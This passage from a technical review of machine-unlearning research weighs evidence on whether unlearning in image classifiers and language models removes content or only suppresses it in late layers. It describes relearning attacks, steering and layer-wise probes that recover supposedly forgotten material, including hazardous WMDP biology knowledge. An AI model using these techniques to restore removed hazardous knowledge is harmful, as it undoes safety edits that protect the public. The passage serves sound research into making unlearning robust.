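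The exception was plain fine-tuning on the retain set, which uses no forget-set images. When every layer was trained, the model still recognised 47.67% of the forgotten class. That figure was 0% when only the output layer was trained, and retained accuracy fell by about one point. An output layer trained without examples of a class apparently soon stops predicting it.

Results on CIFAR-100 are a little less clear-cut. With ten classes to forget, training only the output layer left accuracy on those classes at 2.32% for random labels and 4.18% for SalUn, while full training left almost none. For NegGrad+, training only the output layer removed all accuracy on the forgotten classes, but accuracy on the retained classes fell to 66.85%, compared with 70.80% when all layers were trained. One method failed in both versions, leaving more than half of the forgotten images correctly labelled. It uses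 singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of hidden states, to suppress the directions used for the forgotten classes.

These experiments establish that changing the output layer is enough to pass the usual output tests of class unlearning, with the hidden states unchanged. They don't establish what happens when all the layers can train. Gao and colleagues measured the alignment between each class's row of output weights and its class mean, and found that it had fallen for the forgotten class but mostly not for the retained classes. They conclude that the network forgets by shifting its last-layer weights alone, but the alignment would also fall if the row stayed fixed and the class mean moved. Habbati and colleagues induced forgetting with a frozen output layer, which shows that the hidden states can change enough to cause forgetting by themselves.

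The features do change under full training. The nearest-mean rule correctly classified 93.99% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class in the original model, 80.25% after random-label unlearning, 52.00% after NegGrad+, and 47.06% after retraining. How the change is distributed across layers therefore depends on the method, and the claim that most methods only move the boundary is too strong even for the networks with the best evidence for it.

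### Looking retrained under one test

Yong and colleagues compared seven unlearning methods with ten models retrained with different random seeds, mostly using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Their probe reached 98.20% on the forgotten class in the original model but only 45.14% in a retrained one, far below the 77.35% that Gao and colleagues found for a retrained model with the same architecture and dataset. The two groups trained their networks differently, and Yong and colleagues trained their probe for only ten epochs at a low learning rate, which may have lowered its score. The retrained score evidently varies between experiments, so one paper's score can't serve as the baseline for another.

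SCRUB looks almost perfect against the paper's own retrained control. The probe reached 46.02% on the forgotten class, less than a point above the control, and 98.08% on the retained classes. The next two closest scores came from badly damaged models. Boundary Shrink scored 49.38%. UNSIR, which trains on noise designed to ruin a class and then repairs the network on retained data, scored 54.18%, but its output accuracy on retained classes was 27.55%. Several methods whose outputs showed perfect forgetting had probe scores between 70% and 83%.

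SCRUB matches retrained models on probe accuracy but not on two other measures. Centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two networks arrange their hidden states identically, averaged 0.80 on forget-set images between a retrained model and the reference set of retrained models. SCRUB scored 0.517, lower than the model before unlearning (0.580). On retained images, the average shift in SCRUB's hidden states had a cosine of −0.28 with the shift that retraining produces, compared with 0.54 for a further retrained model. A probe only has to separate the classes, so it can be equally accurate on two networks that arrange their hidden states quite differently.

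The next test was relearning from five images of the forgotten class. Seven of the ten retrained models got back to 90% accuracy on the class, after 44 to 48 epochs. SCRUB did so in four or five epochs, but its accuracy on all other classes dropped to 0%, which suggests that it had started to give every image the forgotten label. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights most specific to the forget set, gives more convincing evidence of leftover content. It recovered in 25 to 35 epochs with about 80% accuracy on the retained classes, against 36% to 58% for the retrained models. But a class that a linear probe can detect is evidently not always easy to relearn, since Amnesiac, another unlearning method, never recovered in three runs even though the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class was 74.68%, slightly higher than for SSD.

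### Features that retraining adds

The comparisons so far test only whether unlearning left behind something it should have removed. Dolgova and colleagues also test whether features that should be present are missing. They take the strongest principal components of each network's last hidden states, record each component's value for every image in a fixed set, and group components with similar patterns across 20 training runs, counting each group as one feature. Their discrepancy score is zero when every feature of one set of models has a close counterpart in the other set, and rises when strong features have none.

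In their main experiment, they trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-100 and deleted one class from each of the 20 groups, a fifth of the data. Retraining removed some of the original model's features and added others, in roughly equal measure, so an unlearning method that only removes features cannot match the retrained model.

A small theoretical example shows how deletion can create a feature. Each input contains one number, the shortcut, whose sign gives the label, and two other numbers. In the retain set, the sign of those two numbers' product also gives the label. In the forget set, it gives the opposite label, and the values are large enough to cancel the retain set's signal exactly, so the original network learns only the shortcut. However small the forget set is, removing it makes the product informative, and a retrained network depends on the product so heavily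 that the shortcut's relative strength tends to zero.

Random-label unlearning does not reproduce this change. If the forget set is a fraction ε of the data, the shortcut ends up (1 − ε)/(2ε) times as strong as the new feature, or 49.5 times for a forget set of 1%. Adding ordinary training on the retain set does not change this limit. Gradient ascent reaches the same balance between the two features as retraining from scratch, but can take nearly as long. Because the data were constructed to make the signals cancel, the example proves that such cases exist but not how common they are. The ViT-Tiny result suggests that real networks also gain features.

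Dolgova and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on ViT-Tiny. The methods mostly did well on standard output tests, but the resulting models' internal features differed widely. Some stayed close to the original model's features, while others moved far from them without getting nearer to the retrained model's. To see whether this matters, the researchers froze each network and trained a new output layer to recognise flowers in a separate dataset, Flowers-102. Accuracy was 90.29% with the retrained model's features and 89.71% with the original's. After random-label unlearning it was 75.46%, the lowest of the eight, and on the flower images that model also lacked more of the retrained model's features than any other.

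This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who treated random-label unlearning as a leading example of a method that leaves features intact. The networks and forget sets differ, but both findings can hold for a single network. Its hidden states may still separate the forgotten class from the others after losing many useful features that retraining would have kept, so a claim that features survived should specify which ones. The feature-change account fits this pattern no better, since it predicts that the altered features are the ones that encode the forgotten content.

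### Where in the network the change appears

Most of these measurements come from the last hidden state, which is a late layer. Yong and colleagues also compared ResNet-18's hidden states at three earlier points. At all three, the original model already had an alignment of about 0.9 with a retrained model. Most unlearned models stayed in that range, and only Boundary Shrink and UNSIR had lower alignment at these earlier points. Clear differences between the other methods appeared at the last hidden state.

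The late-layer account correctly predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence that unlearning is shallow because retraining also produces it, including in vision transformers. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* also reports that how the change develops across layers depends on the architecture. In ViT, which attends across the whole image in every block, the change is abrupt and occurs in the late blocks. It builds up in stages in Swin-T, which attends within local windows and merges them in deeper layers.

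Early layers with high alignment could still hold a small amount of class-specific information, because the score reflects the overall arrangement of the hidden states. Probing each earlier layer in both the unlearned and the retrained model would be a better test. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Yong and colleagues report such a test, so for image classifiers the claim about early features rests mainly on similarity scores.

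### Forcing the change deeper

Gao and colleagues use a class-mean classifier to prevent unlearning from succeeding by moving the output layer. At the start of each epoch, they compute the mean hidden state of every class, centre and rescale these means, set the rows of the output layer to them, and freeze the rows. The unlearning loss can then train only the feature layers. Misaligning a row no longer works, because the next epoch resets it to the class's new mean. To make the model stop predicting a class, training has to scatter that class's images among the other classes.

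That turns out to be hard. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten, in percent.

| Method with class-mean classifier | Output accuracy, forgotten class | Probe accuracy, forgotten class | Output accuracy, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 80.70 | 85.71 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 78.07 | 84.68 | 94.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 54.50 | 68.02 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 33.78 | 60.68 | 92.51 |
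| UNSIR | 12.91 | 31.16 | 91.79 |
| Retrained, ordinary classifier | 0.00 | 77.35 | 94.74 |

Random-label unlearning now barely works, since the model still labels four in five images of the "forgotten" class correctly. Gao and colleagues state that their approach consistently brings probe accuracy below that of retraining, but their figures contradict this for random labels and SalUn on CIFAR-10. Of the five methods, only UNSIR stays below retraining in all six settings. UNSIR's probe accuracy of 31.16% is 46 points below the retrained model's, so it has destroyed features that a network would have had without ever seeing the class. That may suit someone who wants the class to be unrecognisable, but it is further from the retrained model's accuracy than the result of ordinary random-label unlearning, which is too high.

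With the remedy, UNSIR's retained accuracy is only about 2 points below the original model's on CIFAR-10, and closer to 4 points below on Tiny-ImageNet with one or 20 classes forgotten. The remedy adds one forward pass over the data per epoch. It forces some feature layer to change, but that change could be confined to layers 14 to 17 of a ResNet-18. Gao and colleagues leave the extension to deeper layers for later research.

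Other remedies edit the hidden states directly. Yong and colleagues place *Erase at the Core* (2026), by Jaewon Lee, Yongwoo Kim and Donghyun Kim, in this growing group, which includes projection, contrastive training and adversarial erasure. They tested two versions of a method called POUR. POUR-P projects the last hidden state and leaves earlier layers unchanged. It kept 98.36% accuracy on the retained classes and came closer than most methods to the retrained model's arrangement, but the probe still scored 83.38% on the forgotten class, the highest for any unlearned model they tested. Neural collapse may explain this, because projecting out the direction of one class mean would send that class's images to the centre of the remaining means, and a linear probe with offsets can identify the centre as easily as any other position. POUR-D, which trains the network instead, lowered the probe's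 score to 70.24% but lost about 1.5 points of accuracy on the retained classes.

The singular-value method in Gao and colleagues' tests also works by projection. When it was used to forget one CIFAR-10 class, its probe score of 61.80% was the lowest of any method using an ordinary classifier. When it was used to forget three classes, output accuracy on them was still 57.43%. Directions shared by several classes are presumably harder to remove without harming the remaining classes.

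Dolgova and colleagues come closest to a correction that moves features towards those of a retrained model, not just away from those of the original. They took a model unlearned with SalUn and added the features it lacked relative to a retrained model to its hidden states in steps, training a new output layer each time. This recovered most of the accuracy lost on flowers and on a second dataset of cats and dogs, whereas adding random features did not. When they also removed features that the retrained model lacks, the unlearned model behaved more like the retrained one under relearning. But the procedure takes the missing features from retrained models, which unlearning is meant to make unnecessary.

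## Comparing language models' hidden states before and after unlearning

The main evidence for the late-layer account in language models comes from running the same question through a model before and after unlearning and comparing the hidden states layer by layer. The result depends on the similarity measure, because the two common measures ignore different kinds of change.

### Cosine similarity and CKA

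The cosine similarity of two hidden states a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their lengths. A high value means less than it seems to, because all of a transformer's hidden states tend to point partly in one shared direction. Suppose each state has a shared part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 1 that is specific to the question. Two unrelated questions whose specific parts are at right angles then have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99. Unlearning could replace everything specific to a question and still leave the cosine at 0.99. Xiang and colleagues found high cosines between unrelated questions in their own base model, and therefore interpret only the relative differences between layers and models.

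Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of hidden states. Let X and Y hold the states of the original and unlearned models for the same inputs, one input per row, after subtracting each column's mean. In its common linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ignores any shift common to all inputs, any rotation of the whole space and any overall change of scale. It also gives little weight to directions in which the states vary little. If the states vary along two uncorrelated directions with variances of 100 and 1, deleting the second direction completely lowers CKA from 1 to 0.99995. A single fact about one author could easily lie in such a direction.

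### The multilingual study

Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Gemma2-9B (42 layers) on its 200 invented authors in one or more languages, then made the models unlearn two of them. They mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), with "I don't know" replies as the preferred answers. They repeated some experiments with gradient ascent and NPO, but the layer-by-layer curves are for Qwen2.5-7B after DPO.

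For each forget-set question, Xiang and colleagues compared the hidden states at the question's final token in the fine-tuned and unlearned models. The cosine similarity stayed very high up to roughly layer 19 of 28, then dropped sharply. They conclude that unlearning changes how the model decodes an answer but leaves its encoding of the sensitive knowledge largely intact.

Their other measurements support this conclusion less clearly. After scaling every hidden state to length 1, they measured the distance between the two models' average states. For most languages, this distance was about the same at every layer, so unlearning had already shifted the early hidden states by some amount shared across questions. The change that grew in the late layers was specific to each question. For Chinese, however, the distance spiked at around layers 8 to 18 of 28, which covers most of the middle third.

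The researchers also expected successful unlearning to bring the hidden states close to those of the base model, which had never seen the invented authors. Instead, the unlearned model was about as far from the base model as the fine-tuned model was, and they treat this as a sign that the knowledge remained. But the base model is the wrong standard, because a retrained model would also have moved away from it while learning about the other 198 authors. They did not include a retrained model, although on TOFU it would have taken just one more fine-tuning run.

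### Why a late drop is weak evidence of late suppression

If unlearning changes the model's answer but barely changes the output layer, the final hidden state has to change. After DPO, for example, the model answers "I'm not sure" instead of giving a name. A drop in similarity by the last of the 28 layers therefore mostly confirms that unlearning worked.

The study also found the same drop without any unlearning. In the fine-tuned model, the hidden states for an English question and its translation were similar through most layers, then diverged as the model prepared to answer in two different languages. When the researchers told the model to answer both questions in English, much of the late divergence disappeared. Late-layer similarity evidently depends a lot on which words come next.

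The high similarity in the earlier layers is more informative, but an early edit whose effect grows with depth could also produce it. For example, suppose that an edit in layer 4 of 28 changes the hidden state by 1% of its length, at right angles to it, and that each later layer multiplies the relative difference by 1.2. The cosine similarity between the original and edited states is then 0.998 after layer 14, 0.988 after layer 19 and 0.78 after layer 28. In this invented example, an early edit leaves the similarity high for two-thirds of the network before it drops.

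The comparison also depends on which token's hidden states are used. A question about an author names the author before its final token, and the model may retrieve facts about the author at the name. If unlearning damaged this retrieval in layer 8, the final token's hidden state might not show the damage until attention moved information there from the name, perhaps ten layers later. Comparing the hidden states at the author's name would test this.

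A model that had never seen the two authors might produce the same curve. It would still process the question as an ordinary English question about a writer, and differ from the fine-tuned model only once it needed a fact it lacked. Retrained vision transformers also differ from the original mainly in their later layers. Without a retrained language model for comparison, we can't tell from the curve whether the result is suppression or faithful unlearning.

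### Other languages and steering

Asking about the forgotten authors in other languages gives more direct evidence of what survived unlearning. Xiang and colleagues scored answers out of 100, using a separate model to judge whether each answer and the true one implied each other. Before unlearning, one Qwen model that had learned the facts in all five languages scored 95 on forget-set questions in English and 100 in Chinese. Unlearning in English lowered the English score by 88 points, the Turkish score by 49, the German score by 45 and the Chinese score by only 8. However, the model had learned each fact once per language, so the Chinese answers may have come from a separate copy.

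The result for a model that learned the facts only in Turkish is harder to explain. It scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. A change confined to late layers that handle only English would not cause that drop. The study attributes this transfer to disrupted hidden states shared between languages, but concludes from the cosine curves that the shared space is largely intact. Both results are possible if the suppression happens in late layers but is not specific to one language, because those layers learned to refuse whenever the shared hidden state identified one of the two authors.

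The best evidence for suppression in this study comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states, or subtracting one, while the model runs. Xiang and colleagues made the fine-tuned model unlearn a different set of authors and computed the average direction in which each layer's hidden states moved. They then subtracted these directions from the hidden states of the first unlearned model as it answered questions about its own forgotten authors. This recovered over half of the lost score in English in Qwen, and nearly all of it in Gemma. Random directions of the same size recovered much less. Since the directions came from other authors, they couldn't have supplied the missing facts, which must still have been in the model. The researchers tuned the steering strength on the forget set itself, so these results are upper limits on how much steering recovers.

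Steering worked in both middle and late layers, but this doesn't show where the suppression happens. For English questions in Qwen, the subtracted vector was half as long as the hidden state, whereas two states of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 differ by only about 14% of their length. Subtracting such a large vector in a middle layer could keep later layers from producing a refusal even if unlearning had barely changed that middle layer.

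### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026, first released in 2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues followed hidden states through both unlearning and relearning. They call forgetting reversible if brief relearning restores accuracy on the forget set to nearly its original level. They call it catastrophic if unlearning also makes accuracy on the retain set collapse. Ideal forgetting is irreversible and non-catastrophic.

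The comparison uses four diagnostics. Two are based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of hidden states varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine between the main direction before and after unlearning. PCA shift is how far the average hidden state moves along the original model's two main directions. The mean PCA distance is the size of this shift averaged over layers. The third diagnostic is centered kernel alignment (CKA). The fourth, Fisher information, averages the squared gradient for each weight to estimate how sensitive the model is to changes in that weight.

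Most of the experiments used Yi-6B, which has 32 layers, with scientific abstracts and computer code as the data. A single unlearning request caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. CKA and PCA similarity stayed near 1 throughout the network, with slight dips in the early and final layers that disappeared after relearning. These dips at both ends differ somewhat from the pattern in the multilingual study. The small changes in hidden states are unsurprising because the model forgot little. Gradient ascent, the unlearning method used for these similarity measurements, lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate.

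A sequence of 100 requests had much larger effects. The table shows the results for gradient ascent, where relearning used all the forgotten data. Accuracies are in percent, and the distances are for forget-set inputs.

| Learning rate | Stage | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | After unlearning | 16.8 | 14.4 | 9.6 |
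| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | After relearning | 80.8 | 65.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | After unlearning | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | After relearning | 80.0 | 65.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | After unlearning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 133.2 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | After relearning | 2.1 | 1.8 | 104.6 |

At the two lower learning rates, the forgetting was catastrophic but reversible, and the hidden states returned most of the way to their original positions, while at the highest rate the forgetting was irreversible and the hidden states stayed far away. Training on random labels gave the same pattern. NPO did less damage. Even at the highest rate, the researchers class its result with only six requests as reversible and non-catastrophic. Experiments on other models, including the newer Qwen3-14B, gave broadly similar accuracy patterns.

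Xu and colleagues interpret full recovery as a sign that the information had been suppressed, not erased, which is plausible but not established by their controls. They used the forget set itself as the relearning data, so the model could have learned the content again, and its accuracy ended slightly above the original. The unlearned model also scored only 14% on retained text, so it had lost much of its general ability with language and code. Regaining that ability would raise accuracy on the forget set whether or not anything specific to that set had survived. To separate these explanations, they would need to give the same brief training to a model retrained without the forget set.

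The irreversible cases have a different problem, because relearning can also harm the model. In one GradDiff run with six requests at the highest learning rate, forget-set accuracy fell from 77.0% after unlearning to 61.6% after relearning on the same data. If relearning used the same high learning rate as unlearning, it may explain some of the failure to recover after 100 requests.

The researchers found one seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic case. They combined GradDiff with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights most important for forgetting. After 50 unlearning requests, forget-set accuracy was 37.8%, and relearning raised it only to 46.9%. Retain-set accuracy had fallen by almost 10 points, so "non-catastrophic" understates the damage. More importantly, the relearning used only retained data, while in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore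 performance.

The mean PCA distance in that case was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 after gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, where the model recovered completely. The distance alone therefore doesn't determine whether forgetting is reversible. Xu and colleagues claim only that it predicts recovery when the amount and source of relearning data are fixed.

They also argue that small changes near the output can ruin accuracy while leaving the deeper features intact. This can happen, as Gao and colleagues showed in image classifiers by training only the output layer. But the mathematical expansion behind the argument includes a term for an edit in every layer, each carried forward through the layers after it, so it is no reason to expect the edit to be in the late layers.

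### Minor components and resistance to relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied the directions in which hidden states move rather than the depth at which they do. They applied PCA to the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward networks on forget-set text. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed the outputs mainly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were more likely to persist.

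Their explanation is that many texts share the dominant directions, so training on almost any similar text pushes the model back along them. In a simplified linear analysis, relearning for T steps reverses a fraction of roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

of the change along a component with variance σ², where c is a constant. For example, by the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along a component with variance 100, it has reversed only 3% of the change along a component with variance 1.

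Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average direction and the dominant components from the hidden states before calculating the unlearning loss. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the feed-forward outputs for forget-set text to be at right angles to the original outputs. They also tested CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. Their relearning test is stricter than the one in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They divided the forget-set questions into two parts that shared as little information as possible. After unlearning the whole set, they retrained the model on one part, which held 80% of the questions, and measured accuracy on the other 20%.

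The table gives accuracy on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, in percent. The original model scored 57.6%, and guessing would give about 25%.

| Technique added | RMU, after unlearning | RMU, after relearning | MLP Breaking, after unlearning | MLP Breaking, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
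| CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU alone makes little difference. With MLP Breaking, most of the improvement comes from CIR, though adding MCU lowers accuracy after relearning by a further 5.6 points. Both techniques avoid the dominant components, so the results support avoiding those components more than they support MCU itself. The model that combined both techniques with MLP Breaking kept nearly all its general knowledge, scoring 64.7% on the broad MMLU test compared with 65.1% originally.

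This result casts doubt on using CKA to judge whether forgetting will last. Xu and colleagues treat high CKA as a sign of reversibility and argue that durable erasure needs substantial change in the hidden states. But CKA is barely sensitive to changes along minor components, so a model could keep a CKA near 1 and still resist relearning. High CKA may predict easy recovery only for methods such as gradient ascent, which mainly change the dominant components.

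### What fast relearning shows about depth

Relearning is most informative when the model recovers facts that the relearning data don't contain, as in the test by Xiao and colleagues. The RMU model's accuracy on the held-out questions rose from 28.7% to 54.6%, close to the original model's 57.6%. Relearning could have restored some general skill at multiple-choice questions, and we can't tell how much without a retrained model for comparison. Still, recovery this close to the original suggests that much of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

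Fine-tuning that can change every layer can undo a small edit wherever it was made, so the quick return of unlearned facts does not show that unlearning acted in the late layers. RMU, for example, usually targets a middle layer, and its effects were still easy to reverse. If unlearning shifted the hidden states at layer 7 of 32 and relearning shifted them back, the facts would return as quickly as if relearning had removed a refusal at layer 30.

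A test of how deep unlearning goes would have to restrict which layers can relearn. Suppose researchers froze layers 1 to 21 of 32, trained the remaining layers on part of the forget set, and found that the held-out facts returned. The frozen layers might still have been passing on the information, but the late layers could also have stored the facts in their weights. Freezing layers narrows down where the content survived, but researchers would need to examine the hidden state at layer 21 to decide between these two possibilities.

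## Reading forgotten content from hidden states

If a probe can read a forgotten answer from an unlearned model's hidden state at layer 21 of 32, the answer, or information that reveals it, is still present at that layer. Several studies report such results in language models, but few ran the same probe on a model that never learned the content.

### Training a probe at each layer

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, uses a typical probing procedure. For each question, the researchers prepare two inputs, one ending in a correct answer and one in a wrong answer, where possible a mistake the model itself made. They run both through the frozen model and save the last token's hidden state h after every layer. For each layer they train a probe, a logistic regression that learns a vector w and a number c so that w·h + c is high for correct answers and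 low for wrong ones. One set of questions trains the probes, a second picks the best layer, and a third gives the final score, because the best of 32 probes would score well on the second set partly by luck.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes three controls for this. Shuffling the training labels should reduce the probe's performance to chance. Compressing each hidden state to 64 random combinations of its entries shows how well a probe performs on a much cruder version. Training the same classifier on short character sequences from the text instead of hidden states shows how well it performs from the wording alone.

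### What each kind of probe can detect

| Method | What training adjusts | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One direction, or one per answer option, using labelled examples | A choice between given answers | Content that no flat surface separates |
| Unsupervised probe | One direction, using pairs of opposite answers without labels | A consistent difference between the two answers | The truth, if some other difference is more consistent |
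| Generative probe | A whole new output layer, using questions with full answers | An answer of several tokens | Content that needs further processing before a linear map can read it |
| Logit lens | Nothing | Tokens already in the format that the output layer reads | Content in any other format |

Researchers like linear probes because they are too simple to compute much on their own. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cautions that this makes it less likely, but not impossible, that a probe has learned the task instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. A low score is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the information may be absent or merely not linearly accessible.

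The usual unsupervised probe, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that assigns probabilities to a question's two opposite answers so that they add up to one and are far from a half. The probe trains without labels, so it can't learn the answers from them, but researchers use a few labels afterwards to determine which end of the direction means "true".

The logit lens has nothing to train, so it avoids the problem of the probe learning the answer. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, applied it to the 32-layer Zephyr-7B and took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D scored highest as the answer to each WMDP biology question. At the best layer, accuracy was 66.2% for the original model, 48.2% for a version trained to refuse these questions, 38.6% after NPO and 31.8% after RMU. Łucki and colleagues concluded that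 unlearning removes knowledge from hidden states more effectively than refusal training does. But RMU works by displacing hidden states, so the knowledge may still be there in a form the output layer can't decode.

Lee and colleagues found a case where this apparently happened. They trained a 16-layer Llama model to answer "I don't know" to TOFU questions, then scored each layer from 0 (content intact) to 1 (content as absent as in a retrained model). For the answer "historical fiction", the overall score was 0.801 under the lens but 0.209 when the original model's later layers processed the same hidden states. At layer 13 (counting from 0), the answer's log-probability under the lens was 2.465 nats lower than in the original model, compared with 0.926 nats lower for the retrained model. When a hidden state appears to contain less of a fact than the hidden state of a model never trained on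 it, the format has more likely changed than the content been lost.

Lee and colleagues also tested the lens on 60 models, half of them trained on the forget set. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.927, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the models had gone through unlearning, so the test doesn't cover displaced states. The same doubt applies to *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), which treats a lens recall of 1.50% on forgotten English facts as confirmation that they are gone. Recall of retained facts hardly changed, which rules out general damage but not a change of format. One remedy is the tuned lens, which trains a separate linear translation for each layer (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026), but that training could again supply part of the answer.

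### The Harry Potter model

The best-known early probing result, from 2024, concerns "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned on text in which generic terms replaced those specific to Harry Potter. It scored 77% lower than the original model on their measure of familiarity with the books, which counts references to the stories when the model continues a passage.

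Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, used GPT-4 to create 1,239 trivia questions. Each had a right answer, an easy wrong answer, and a hard wrong answer that was more plausible and closer to the books. They trained a linear probe and an unsupervised probe at every layer to pick the right answer from two. On easy questions, the linear probes did about as well on the unlearned model as on the original, and both were more accurate than the original model's own answers. On hard questions, the linear probes did slightly worse on the unlearned model than on the original. The unsupervised probes were erratic across layers in the unlearned model, and on hard questions they were barely as accurate as the models' own answers.

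The unlearned model's outputs weren't clean, although later work often cites this result as evidence of knowledge hidden behind clean outputs. The model answered the two-choice questions nearly as well as the original and did better on short-answer trivia, though it had mostly stopped using Harry Potter vocabulary when continuing a story. The easy questions are also a weak test of knowledge, since someone who had never opened the books could rule out many wrong answers because they don't sound like Harry Potter. The probes may have outperformed the original model's own answers partly by learning that cue. Lynch and colleagues could not measure how much, because they had no comparison model that hadn't seen the books.

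### A decoder at every layer

The most ambitious probing experiment so far is in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, the September 2026 paper by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues that also contains the theorem on insensitive output layers. They wanted a probe that could write out a forgotten answer instead of choosing one. For each layer ℓ they made a copy of the unlearned model's output layer and trained it to predict each token of the true answer from the layer-ℓ hidden state. The training loss for a question q with answer a is

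−Σₜ log P(aₜ | R⁽ˡ⁾(q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)),

where R⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state after layer ℓ for the question and the earlier answer tokens. The model itself stays frozen. The probe trained on 80% of the forget-set questions for at most 50 passes, stopping early if it no longer improved, and then generated answers to the other 20%.

The TOFU experiments applied NPO, SimNPO and RMU to Llama-3.2-1B, and a separate language model checked whether each generated answer implied the true one. For almost every method, answers read from hidden states scored higher than the model's own output.

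Two tests used MUSE's news articles and Llama-2-7B, with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two methods designed for greater robustness, SURE and SAM. In the first, the model had to continue an article word for word. The probes recovered a good deal of the text from several layers. The paper describes all the outputs as nearly free of it, but their overlap with the true text varied by method. NPO, SURE and SAM scored between 0.0 and 0.3, SimNPO scored 13.9 and GradDiff 22.5, against 56.3 for the original model. The second test asked short factual questions about the articles. The probes beat the outputs of every method, but only in the final layers. Unlearning had not removed much of this knowledge from the outputs, which scored 38.7 to 53.4, compared with 63.7 for the original model.

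The researchers rewrote WMDP's biology questions so that Zephyr-7B had to answer in its own words, and a language model graded how much hazardous knowledge each answer contained. After unlearning with GradDiff, NPO or SimNPO, Zephyr-7B's outputs scored almost zero, but the probes again recovered substantial content.

In one example of such a recovery, a MUSE question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. The models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while probes at layer 28 (counting from 0 to 31) all gave the correct answer, 2005. That answer may not come from the forgotten article, because John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 was world news and a model that had never seen the article could also have produced the year. If it does come from the article, the example would suggest that the answer was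 suppressed in the last three layers.

### Why RMU looks clean to one probe and not another

Li and colleagues reported that linear probes recovered almost nothing from an RMU model's hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* found the opposite with generative probes. RMU had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, at 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but it leaked considerably more than either of them under the generative probe.

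Both probes are linear maps from the hidden state, but they are trained on different tasks. The generative probe maps hidden states to token scores. The earlier probe, which *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) also used, trains on half of the questions to predict which of four options is right, and is tested on the other half. The right letter changes from question to question, so this probe works only if the hidden state it reads contains the result of comparing the options. RMU can reduce its accuracy to chance just by disrupting that comparison. The generative probe doesn't depend on the comparison, and it can use the hidden states at every token of the answer.

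This explanation is plausible, but the two results also differ in training data and scoring. If the researchers used most of the benchmark, the generative probe was trained on hundreds of correct answers about dangerous biology. The grader also gave partial marks, some of which a probe could earn by writing competent biology of roughly the right kind. RMU's ranking below NPO and SimNPO is firmer evidence, since all three were tested with the same probe and questions. Even that ranking could reflect how well each model had kept its general knowledge of biology, which a probe can also use.

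### Training a model against its probes

The paper's remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), makes the probe part of the unlearning loss. At each chosen layer, a probe first learns to predict the forget-set text as well as it can from the current hidden states. The model then trains to make those probes fail, by minimising

L_forget + αL_retain − (β/n) Σ L_probe,

where the sum is over the n chosen layers. L_forget is the NPO loss and L_retain the ordinary loss on retained data. The minus sign rewards the model for a high probe loss. The chosen layers were 8, 10, 12 and 14 on TOFU, where the model's layers run from 0 to 15, and 24, 26, 28 and 30 on MUSE, where they run from 0 to 31. On MUSE, therefore, PARS puts no direct pressure on the early or middle layers.

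The table shows the main results, where lower scores mean less leakage. Relearning trained the model on a small part of the forget set for 75 steps. The 64-sample column shows whether the content reappears when the model's answer to the same question is randomly sampled 64 times.

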